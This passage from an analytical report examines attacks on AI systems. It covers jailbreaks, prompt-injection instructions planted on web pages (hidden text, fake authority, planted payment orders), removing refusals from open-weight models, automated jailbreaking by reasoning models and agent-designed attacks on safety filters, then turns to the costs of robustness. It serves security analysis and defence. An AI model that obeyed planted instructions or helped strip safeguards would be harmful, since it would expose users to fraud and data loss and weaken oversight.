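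Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but that rate may not hold for modified versions of the attack. In 2023, changing a few words was enough to revive many jailbreaks that OpenAI had blocked. Anthropic's classifier may generalise better because it targets the behaviour that the technique produced, but finding out requires a tester who tries to get around it.

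Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. It expects people to keep finding narrower ones and says no model will probably ever resist every jailbreak.

### Instructions planted on web pages

By contrast, indirect prompt injection has been attempted often, with hardly any known successes. In an April 2026 post, Google described searching Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google's researchers first looked for phrases typical of planted instructions. Most of the matches were harmless, often because they came from articles about prompt injection. The researchers then used Gemini to pick out text that seemed out of place on its page, and people checked what remained.

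Many of the instructions they found were pranks, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some website owners wanted assistants to add useful context to a summary, recommend their business over others or leave the site alone. One sent assistants to a page that never finished loading, probably to waste their resources.

Only a few of the instructions were meant to steal data, and others told assistants to delete the files on a user's computer. Most of these malicious instructions looked like experiments by individuals. The researchers saw little sign that anyone had adopted the more advanced methods security researchers published in 2025.

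Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. At that pace, it would triple in a year. But Google did not publish the number of pages, so the increase could reflect a modest number of new experiments.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported more alarming findings from its own monitoring of the web. Its March 2026 report, *Fooling AI Agents*, catalogues 22 techniques for planting instructions in web pages. Some website authors shrink the text to zero size or make it white on a white background. Others encode it, split it across several parts of the page, or have the page assemble it after loading. But the most common way to deliver an instruction was as plain visible text, and 85.2% of the methods for persuading the model were social engineering, such as a false claim of authority.

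Unit 42's most detailed case is a page selling supposed military glasses, with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The scammer hid instructions in the page for any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. He or she made 24 separate attempts and labelled many of them by technique in the code. The attack was adaptive in its aim, since the scammer designed it for automated advertisement review. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed review system.

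The security company Forcepoint found attempts at payment fraud, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. One page contained a complete PayPal transaction and step-by-step instructions for assistants that can make payments. The same templates appeared on several websites, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

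Unit 42 writes that attackers are actively using prompt injection as a weapon, while Google stresses how simple the attempts are. Both can be true, because Unit 42 usually can't see whether an attack succeeded and so grades its severity by the attacker's intent. It rates a hidden request to delete a database as critical even if no assistant would obey it. Of the attempts it graded, 14.2% aimed to destroy data, but the largest group, 28.6%, only tried to make an assistant produce irrelevant text.

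### Why jailbreaks left a clearer record

Someone who plants text on a web page gets much less feedback than a jailbreaker, and usually can't tell whether an assistant has read the page, which model it used or why it ignored the text. The scammer seems to have made 24 attempts because he couldn't find out which technique worked. Including so many also made his page easier to spot. He could have practised on a public chatbot, but he had no obvious way to test a private advertisement checker without submitting advertisements to it.

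He also has less to gain, because several things have to go right before he earns anything. If a page has $V$ visits a month, a share $a$ of them comes from AI assistants, a share $r$ of those assistants can make payments, and the planted text works on a share $p$ of these, the expected number of fraudulent payments is

$$S = V \cdot a \cdot r \cdot p$$

In an invented example, a page containing an attack receives 100,000 visits a month, 1% of them from assistants, and 1% of those assistants can make payments. A 5% success rate would then produce one payment every two months. Kurakin and colleagues found that reused human-written attacks worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models, which suggests that even 5% may be too high. But if 20% of the assistants could make payments, the same page would produce ten payments a month without any improvement in attack methods.

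Google similarly says that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that AI systems used to be too unreliable to carry out a malicious instruction even when they accepted it. It expects attempts to become more common and more sophisticated as assistants become more capable and attackers automate their work. The shortage of serious attacks up to early 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how safe an assistant with access to someone's bank account would be later.

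The two kinds of attack also leave traces in different places. A jailbreak happens on the developer's own service, which can keep the whole conversation. A planted instruction sits on the attacker's page, and its effect, if any, appears in somebody else's assistant. Each way of observing attacks leaves gaps:

| Where researchers look | What they can see | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
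| Public forums and prompt collections | The wording of jailbreaks and how they spread | Prompts that people share privately, and what users do with the answers |
| Cybercrime forums | What criminals discuss, buy and sell | Governments, organised groups and people who keep a good method to themselves |
| Developers' own records | Conversations from accounts they investigate | Malicious users who look legitimate, and models that run elsewhere |
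| Crawls of the public web | Text that somebody has planted | Social media, emails and private files, and whether any assistant obeyed |
| A security company's monitoring | Planted text and the ways authors hide it | Most successes, and attacks outside the traffic it monitors |

Google's search was also more likely to find crude attempts than careful ones. It began with well-known phrases, and Google acknowledges that an author who avoided them could escape notice. It worked mostly with static copies of pages, which might not include instructions that a page assembles only after loading, a technique Unit 42 found on the scam page. The selection method helps explain why so few sophisticated attacks turned up, as it does for the phishing pages that analysts reviewed by hand.

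Searching for planted instructions can't measure how often assistants obey them. The companies that run the assistants could estimate this better by checking what an assistant did after reading a suspicious page, including whether it tried to send data or money that its user had never mentioned. Google runs an assistant and can recognise such pages, but its April findings cover only the pages, not what the assistant did after reading them.

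## Open weights, leaked models and automated attacks

A company that runs an assistant on its own servers can monitor the assistant and change it when something goes wrong. If the company publishes the model's weights, it cannot monitor or change the copies that other people download. An attacker with a copy can compute exact gradients and try as many inputs as his hardware allows, without risking the loss of an account. Every user of an open-weight model has white-box access to it, while few spammers have such access to the filters they attack.

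An attacker with his own copy of a model usually wants it to do what its developer trained it to refuse, whereas a spammer wants to get an input past someone else's classifier.

### Removing a model's refusals

Someone with the weights can change the model as well as the prompt. Write $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of changes he can afford to make, including no change at all. The share of harmful requests $x$ that the model $f$ still refuses in the worst case is then

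$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,\min_{m \in \mathcal{M},\; a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\{m(f)\ \text{refuses}\ a(x)\}\right]$$

A developer who tests only the released version reduces $\mathcal{M}$ to a single member, so the result can be too high but not too low. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests models after tampering, warns that evaluations often have this fault. It cites earlier findings that retraining on a few harmful examples can suppress refusals, and that even retraining on harmless data can weaken them.

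Some open models barely need tampering before they will help with hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of two leading open models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers asked again a few times. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder, that model's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive cyber operations either.

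Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. A method called TAR simulates retraining attacks while it trains the model, so that refusals survive them. Another, SEAM, trains the model in such a way that retraining it on harmful material ruins its general abilities. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested both against attackers who don't retrain the model at all. Their more effective attack removes a pattern of internal activity linked to refusal. These are the shares of harmful requests that an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 answered before and after it:

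| Set of harmful requests | Ordinary safety training | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62–68% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33–77% |

TAR's results are ranges because the paper gives two different figures for what seems to be the same test. Even so, TAR clearly made the attack less effective, most of all on BeaverTails. SEAM made little difference.

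These rates count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack produced a harmful answer. An attacker can try all 96 on his own computer, though he rarely needs to. With only five variants, chosen in advance using other requests, Kuo and colleagues still got past SEAM 69% to 95% of the time. A more serious limitation than this counting rule is that another language model judged whether each answer was harmful, and that doesn't show the answer would have helped a criminal. The team also tested only small models, with 1 to 8 billion weights.

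Kuo and colleagues propose a further kind of training that lowers the attacks' success by 10–20%. *Fool's Gold* (2026) notes that the escape rate in their own evaluation was still 49–68%, and cites other work in which retraining that preserves a model's abilities defeated tamper-resistant training in general. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared four recent open models with their predecessors and found that the newer models were "not uniformly" harder to abliterate.

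TAR and SEAM were designed to withstand an attacker who has the weights and retrains the model, but not one who uses the weights in a way that takes fewer resources. An evaluation that grants white-box access can therefore still be too optimistic if it assumes that the attacker will use that access in only one way.

One newer defence plants a decoy in the model so that the attacker removes the wrong pattern. Like MELON's hidden second run, a decoy probably works best on people who don't know about it, and someone with a copy of the model can search for it for as long as they like.

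Kuo and colleagues point out that all these methods leave the knowledge from a model's original training in place. If refusals can't be trusted to last, a developer deciding whether to publish a model should judge it by what it can do when it doesn't refuse. A model without dangerous knowledge is no threat when it stops refusing, whatever its value of $R(f)$.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

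Companies that keep their weights secret still have to worry about open models, because an attacker can use one as a substitute model, to write attacks, or in place of the closed model. How well the last two work depends on how capable the open model is.

Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. On hacking tasks, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, but in a simulated attack on a company network it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

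That narrowing may not have continued. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate from October 2026 that puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

When models improve quickly, a lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. In April, two of those models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

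### What the lag says about transfer

None of these figures measures how often an attack prepared on an open model works on a closed one. That depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes, while benchmarks measure which tasks a model can do. An open model could match a closed one on every benchmark and still refuse different requests, because its developer trained it on different examples. Attacks prepared on a weak model can also transfer well, as they did from the inaccurate copy of MetaMind's classifier.

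Direct tests of transfer give mixed results. Niu and colleagues used public image classifiers to fool commercial models quite often, but the prompt injections that Kurakin and colleagues reused hardly ever worked on recent versions of Gemini. Either result is compatible with a four-month lag.

The lag better indicates which tools an attacker can use unmonitored. If a closed model can now design a certain kind of attack, an open one may be able to do so a few months later, and its developer won't be able to stop attackers by closing their accounts. Open models can also be cheaper. At the companies' listed prices, one run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

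A short lag also gives criminals less reason to jailbreak a closed model. In the model of cost and gain, what a criminal can earn from a jailbreak is

$$G = V_{\text{closed}} - V_{\text{open}}$$

where each $V$ is what the job is worth to him with that model's help. If he could make $10,000 with a closed model and $9,000 with an open one that doesn't refuse (the figures are invented), no jailbreak is worth more than $1,000 to him. The operators of GTG-1002 went to the trouble of deceiving Claude Code, which suggests that in 2025 the difference was still large enough for some attackers. It would be largest just after a closed model takes a big lead.

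### Leaked weights and copied behaviour

Weights can become public against the developer's wishes. In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online, and Meta could not recall the copies people had downloaded.

A model can also be copied by distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. This resembles the substitute training of Papernot and colleagues on a much larger scale, and it needs no break-in. The copy is usually imperfect. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails leading US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits, although it beats GLM-5.2. Such gaps may not matter much for a transfer attack. A distilled model learns to answer as the original does, so attacks might transfer from it better than its benchmark scores suggest, but this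 is a conjecture based on how the copy was made, not a measured result.

### Language models that break published defences

Having the weights makes a tailored attack possible, but somebody still has to design it. In ordinary computer security, that work depends mostly on human ingenuity, as *The Attacker Moves Second* observes, while simple algorithms break defences for image classifiers far better than people can. Even with image classifiers, an expert has usually had to adapt the algorithm to each new defence. If a language model could do this instead, tailoring an attack would take far less expert effort.

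Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, measured how well models do it. From more than 600,000 papers they selected 46 whose image defences they could get to run, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten real ones to be easy to analyse. A model receives the code and 1,000 images, and it breaks a defence if its altered images cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half. The later scores are from the version of *AutoAdvExBench* presented at a conference in July 2025:

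| Attacker | Textbook defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The gap between the columns supports the critics' complaint that laboratory exercises exaggerate what attackers can do to real systems, but it isn't evidence that the surviving defences are robust. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could run only 31 of the 51 real defences in the form it needed, and it got usable gradients from 22. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of a popular toolkit, mainly because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Messy old code protected these defences much as secrecy would have, and better programmers will overcome that obstacle. All the models in the table are more than a year old, so current ones would probably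 break more.

The attempts were cheap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.51 per defence and broke 6 of the 51 real defences, so each success cost about $4.30, excluding the rented GPU. OpenAI's o1 was the most expensive model at $3.74 per defence. An attacker with $100 could try dozens of defences and keep whichever attacks worked.

He would need each defence's code and weights, though, and Carlini and colleagues caution that research code differs from the code in commercial products. A model might also have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training. The team doubts that this helped much, because giving a model the paper describing the attack did not noticeably improve its results.

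### Reasoning models as jailbreakers

An attacker can jailbreak a chatbot through conversation, without writing code or having access to the model's weights. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) told four reasoning models, which plan in private before they answer, to extract harmful instructions from nine other models. Each attacker had ten turns of conversation per request and no human help. They reported an overall success rate of 97.14%.

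That figure means that for 68 of the 70 harmful requests, at least one attacker got the most harmful grade of answer from at least one target. There were 36 pairs of attacker and target. If every pair had the same independent chance $p$ of success, an overall rate of 97.14% would require only

$$1-(1-p)^{36} = 0.9714 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 9.4\%$$

The actual success rates varied widely with both the target and the attacker. Across all four attackers, DeepSeek-V3 gave such an answer to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%, or two of 70. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the requests. Qwen3 235B did so on 13%, and often failed because it revealed its own strategy to the target.

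The study by Hagendorff and colleagues shows that an untrained person can delegate jailbreaking to an automated attacker, but not that such an attacker can jailbreak nearly any model. When the researchers put the requests to the target models directly, even the most compliant model gave the worst grade of answer only about 4% of the time. The study doesn't report a dollar cost, but the attacker needs only a set of instructions and either a subscription or an open model such as DeepSeek-R1.

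Later models resist more attacks, but not all of them. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ran hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but according to the study, the remaining weakness is larger than overall averages suggest.

Persistence still makes a large difference. In 21 scenarios from *Adaptive Adversaries*, automated attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time if only their first message counted, and 8.3–19.0% of the time if they had 15 rounds to adapt. Combining three attackers uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. The defending models had no memory of earlier messages. A provider that kept a record of failed attempts might have stopped many of these attacks before the fifteenth round,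 so the results are better evidence about the models than about a monitored service.

Automated attacks can also perform poorly. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, tried an automated attack tool on the AgentDojo tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tool did little better than the benchmark's original attacks, so the team left it out of the main tests. The paper limits this finding to that tool and model. An attacker who can only run published tools may well do worse than the best results in research papers.

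### Agents that design attack methods

Jailbreaking agents write the attacks themselves. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that write new algorithms for generating attacks. Each agent received more than 30 published methods and their scores, then proposed and tested about a hundred variations, using limited compute for each test.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an open-weight model that OpenAI published as a filter for other language models. The best new method got 80% of 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past the filter, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. A second, independent run reached 75%, so the improvement was probably not luck. The agents also developed methods on three small models and a meaningless practice task. These methods hijacked the 70-billion-weight version of MetaSecAlign in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for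 the best tuned version of an older method.

In the second result, only the algorithm carried over to MetaSecAlign. It used MetaSecAlign's own gradients to build each attack, so this was not a transfer attack. *Claudini* makes no claim about models whose weights the attacker lacks. The agents also mostly recombined ideas from the methods they had received, and did much worse without those methods.

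These results matter to companies that keep their main model secret but protect it with a public filter. An attacker could download the filter and prepare an attack on their own computer. Retraining the filter on private data might change it enough to resist the attack. This setup is probably common, since Grosse and colleagues found that many companies build on third-party models.

Running such an attack is cheap. Each attack on the filter had a budget of $3 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. A GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would finish in about 12 minutes, which costs roughly 60 cents at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. The agents' research costs extra, but someone has to pay for it only once. The research also doesn't require a closed model. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released about two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.6, designed methods that worked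 as well as Claude's or better on MetaSecAlign.

The cost of exploiting ordinary software flaws has also fallen. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. If criminals were slow to adopt new exploits because of the effort involved, as Allodi and colleagues argued, they may now move faster. But the Firefox exploits came from researchers, which doesn't show that criminals have changed their behavior.

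### Patching and retesting

Defenders can automate attacks too. The Claudini paper argues that every new defence should have to survive attacks designed by agents, and a company can run such tests before release for a small fraction of what a team of specialists would cost. If the company hosts the model itself, it can then update the model in response. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) notes that an update can make earlier jailbreaks useless, and that a person usually has to redesign them completely to adapt them. The paper's attack is meant to automate that redesign.

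Whether patching deters attackers depends on the race between the two. Suppose an attack costs $C$ to design and earns $g$ a day until the provider blocks it. It pays only if it survives for longer than

$$T = \frac{C}{g}$$

A hypothetical attack that costs $4,000 to design and earns $100 a day has to work for 40 days to break even, so a provider that patches every week makes it unprofitable. If automation cuts the design cost to $40, the attack breaks even in under ten hours, and weekly patching no longer deters attackers. The provider would have to detect and block attacks within hours. Automated monitoring might make this possible, but the provider would have much less time to check that a patch doesn't break anything for honest users.

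Developers cannot patch a copy of an open-weight model on an attacker's computer. A method for removing its refusals keeps working for as long as the model is useful, so even an expensive method can eventually be worth the money. AISI calls the risk from models with dangerous capabilities persistent and irreversible. Developers can improve the next version, but people who prefer the old one can keep using it.

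Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's claim is plausible for a technology company with engineers on call, which can adopt new tools quickly, and Papadatos's is plausible for a hospital, which depends on suppliers and old equipment.

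### Where the five assumptions now hold

How closely the worst-case attacker resembles a real one depends on who runs the model and where its parts came from.

| Assumption | Open-weight model that the attacker runs himself | Hosted product built on a public model or filter | Closed model on its developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the design | Yes | Mostly, once he identifies the public part | Partly, from publications and the model's behaviour |
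| Access to gradients | Yes | Yes for the public part, though the company may have retrained it | Only on substitutes, unless the weights leak |
| Unlimited queries | Yes | On his own copy, not on the product | No, if the developer monitors accounts |
| Unlimited effort | No, but removing refusals is cheap | No, but agents can do much of the design work | No, and updates can force him to start again |
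| A motive to tailor the attack | Only if the model offers something that less restricted ones don't | Depends on what the product protects | Strongest when the model is well ahead of open ones |

For open-weight models, the first three assumptions are true, and a test of refusals that withholds the weights from the attacker is too optimistic. Gradient access has become realistic for hosted products that rely on a public component, but the company still controls how often people can query the whole system. Outsiders' access has changed least for closed models.

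The assumption about effort has become more realistic for all three, because language models now do work that used to require a specialist. The change is largest where the attacker can practise in private. Motive has changed least predictably, because automation makes tailored attacks worthwhile for smaller gains, while capable open models give some attackers less reason to attack closed ones.

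## What robustness costs in accuracy, computing power and refusals

A company that expects determined attackers can train its model to resist them, but the training takes more computing power and usually causes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If attacks are rare, those mistakes can do more harm than the attacks would have, so the company has to weigh the added mistakes for honest users against the attacks it would prevent.

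### Training on attacked images

The main way to make an image classifier robust is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to lower its loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging alteration of each image that the trainer can find. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as

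$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

Here δ is the alteration, and no pixel may change by more than ε. A white-box attack, usually ten steps of projected gradient descent, approximates the maximum. The trainer attacks a batch of images, adjusts the weights so that the model does better on the altered versions, and repeats the process on the next batch with the adjusted model. The attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

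Robust models lose accuracy for a different reason. Raff and colleagues explain that these models give up weak correlations that ordinary models use, which are useful but easy to manipulate. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a faint texture in the fur identifies cats correctly 97% of the time and the shape of the ears does so 90% of the time. An ordinary model relies on the texture and is 97% accurate. An attacker can reverse the texture with tiny pixel changes but can't reshape the ears. Adversarial training therefore makes the model rely on the ears, so it is 90% accurate with or without an attack. Its accuracy is seven points lower on ordinary photographs, where the texture is still reliable.

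### The best scores so far

RobustBench is a public ranking of robust image classifiers. It tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks. These are some of its results for CIFAR-10 in April 2026, with the usual limit of 8 brightness levels:

| Model | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
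| Best entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Top of the ranking (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Ordinary and robust networks combined (2024) | 95.19% | 69.71% |

The top model, trained by Bartoldson and colleagues, seems to have lost only 1.1 points of ordinary accuracy. But it is a much larger network than the ordinary model in the table and learned from hundreds of millions of synthetic images. They put the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, so the real loss is about six points. Combining two networks recovers some of that accuracy but requires running both.

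The loss of accuracy is larger on harder tasks. In the PubDef comparison, the best adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 17.4 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten, the leading model on RobustBench classifies 75.22% of ordinary images correctly and 42.66% of attacked ones.

Even these scores can be too high, because AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks. One 2024 entry scored 75.28% against it, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the model's extra component lowered the score to 73.10%. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, invites adaptive evaluations for this reason.

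### What more computing power would buy

The top robust CIFAR-10 model took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train. A GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would need about 29 days, which costs roughly $2,100 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. That is cheap for a company but expensive for a model that sorts tiny pictures into ten classes. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes $7822\,ND$ operations for a model with $N$ weights that processes $D$ images. Dividing by nine removes the operations used for the attack, so an ordinary model with 53 million weights that processes 10 million images needs about $4.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations. The robust model therefore took over 2,000 times as many operations, mostly because it was larger and processed more images.

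This helps to reconcile two estimates that seem to conflict. Raff and colleagues write that a robust model can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one, far more than the factor of nine for each round. A company that adds adversarial training to its existing model and data would need about nine times as much computing power, while one that wants the best available robustness could need a thousand times as much each time it trained the model.

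To find out how far more computing could take them, Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on synthetic images of varying quality. They fitted the results with a formula which, for images of perfect quality, reduces to

$$L(N, D) = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first two terms shrink as the model and the training set grow, but $E$ stays the same, so the formula predicts that accuracy on attacked images will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 25,000 leading GPUs running for 3,000 years. At $3 an hour for each GPU, that would cost about $2 trillion. The estimate is very rough because it extrapolates to a billion times the computation used to train the largest model, and it assumes that training methods don't improve. It is still a good reason not to expect larger budgets alone to solve the problem.

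The remaining 10% was partly due to flaws in the test, because some of the altered images no longer showed what their labels said. One labelled "horse" looked like something else to people as well as to the model. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best model. Assuming people would also recognise every image the model got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%.

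The team used these answers and GPT-4's to class 727 of the images as invalid. Excluding those images raises the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The usual test was therefore about six points too pessimistic for this model, for a reason unrelated to the attacker's access or motives. But three researchers are a very small sample, and the count depends on how the team defined an invalid image.

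### A break-even rule

Raff and colleagues offer a simple model for deciding whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy and $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up. A share $p$ of all inputs are attacks, and an error on an attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error. The model assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on anything else. Measured in ordinary errors, the average cost per input is

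$$\text{ordinary: } (1-p)(1-A) + kp$$

$$\text{robust: } (1-p)(1-A+z) + kp(1-A+z)$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that the robust model is cheaper when

$$kp(A-z) > (1-p)z$$

The left side is what robustness gains on attacks, and the right side is what it loses on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error are equally bad, so that $k=1$, the rule simplifies to $pA > z$. In Raff and colleagues' example, a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks. A robust replacement would have to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having.

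Few robust models meet that standard, which is why Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building one. But they acknowledge that the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. If a bank wrongly approves a loan to an honest customer, he may pay it back, or the courts can make him. A fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate. Solving the rule for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

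$$z < \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}$$

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the most accuracy worth giving up for robustness is 0.95 points when $k=1$, 8.7 points when $k=10$ and 47.7 points when $k=100$, where $k$ is the loss from a successful attack divided by the loss from an ordinary error. The advice against robust models therefore depends heavily on $k$, and a company that loses a hundred times as much to a fraudster as to an honest mistake could reasonably reject it.

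### Adding the cost of training

Raff and colleagues then add the extra cost of making the model robust, $D_R$. Their printed equation appears to have a minus sign where it needs a plus, but it is easy to derive the result again. Let $c$ be the cost of an error, the same for attacks and ordinary inputs, and spread $D_R$ over all the inputs that the model will handle. The two models cost the same when

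$$c(1-p)(1-A) + cp = D_R + c(1-A+z)$$

Collecting the terms in $c$ gives

$$c = \frac{D_R}{pA - z}$$

This matches Raff and colleagues' result. Robustness is worthwhile only if an error costs more than this amount. If $z$ is larger than $pA$, robustness is not worthwhile however much an error costs.

Suppose robust training costs an extra $2,000 and lowers accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, again with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs. The denominator is 0.0045. If the model handles a million inputs before the company replaces it, $D_R$ is $0.002 per input, and robust training saves money if an error costs more than about 44 cents. If the model handles only 10,000 inputs, an error must cost more than about $44. For a service that handles many inputs, lost accuracy is therefore likely to matter more than the extra cost of training.

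### Robust models still fail under attack

The break-even rule is too kind to robust models, because they are much less accurate on attacked inputs than on ordinary ones. Replacing $A-z$ with the measured robust accuracy $R$ and solving for $p$ gives the share of attacks at which robustness starts to pay:

$$p^* = \frac{z}{z + kR}$$

In Eykholt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 10.47 points and left the model 51.59% accurate under a gradient-descent attack. The table compares the original rule with the corrected one for that model. The last row applies the corrected rule to the top model on RobustBench, assuming the best ordinary model is 100% accurate.

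| Robust model | Accuracy given up | Assumed accuracy on attacks | $p^*$ for $k=1$ | $k=10$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, original rule | 10.47 points | 82.60% | 11.2% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| Eykholt and colleagues, corrected rule | 10.47 points | 51.59% | 16.9% | 2.0% | 0.20% |
| Top of RobustBench, corrected rule | 6.32 points | 73.71% | 7.9% | 0.9% | 0.09% |

The correction raises the break-even point by roughly half, while varying $k$ changes it by a factor of almost 100. A company would therefore learn more from estimating what an attack would cost it than from measuring robust accuracy more precisely.

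The corrected rule still assumes that the ordinary model fails every time. The ordinary model did better against the black-box Square attack, so robust training added 38.65 points of accuracy instead of about 50, and the break-even share for $k=1$ rises to 21.3%. In this case, robust training is worth modestly less if attackers lack the weights.

It matters much more whether attackers use the kind of alteration the model was trained to resist. If adversarial training against tiny pixel changes doesn't help with the blurring, cropping and rotation that phishers and advertisers have used, attacks that use those methods should not count towards $p$.

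### Attackers respond to the defence

The main objection to the rule is that it treats $p$ as fixed, even though attackers choose targets that are weak and protect something valuable. Raff and colleagues recognise that the rate of attacks varies between applications, but their equations use the same $p$ for the ordinary model and the robust one.

If robustness deters attackers, the rule undervalues it. Suppose that, in the experiment by Eykholt and colleagues with $k=10$, 1.5% of inputs are attacks, which is below the break-even share of 2.0%. Per 100 inputs, the ordinary model does as much harm as 21.8 ordinary errors, and the robust model as much as 24.4. If the robust model deters four-fifths of the attackers, so that $p$ falls to 0.3%, its figure drops to 18.8 and it becomes the better choice.

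A robust model may not discourage that many attackers. At 51.59% robust accuracy, an attacker who can start from any picture has to try about two on average instead of one. That would make little difference to a spammer with thousands of pictures. It could matter more to someone who has to disguise one particular image, or who loses an account whenever an attempt fails.

The same objection applies to relying on a low $p$ in a company's past records. $p$ can rise within days once a working attack method spreads, while training a robust replacement takes much longer. A company would do better to estimate how high $p$ could go if its system became an attractive target, and to check whether that value would change its decision.

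### Refusals as the price of robustness

A language model's errors on ordinary inputs are often over-refusals, or refusals of harmless requests. Developers can make jailbreaks harder by having the model refuse more requests, so a claim of robustness means little without the refusal rate. PIGuard held up best in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, but it also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

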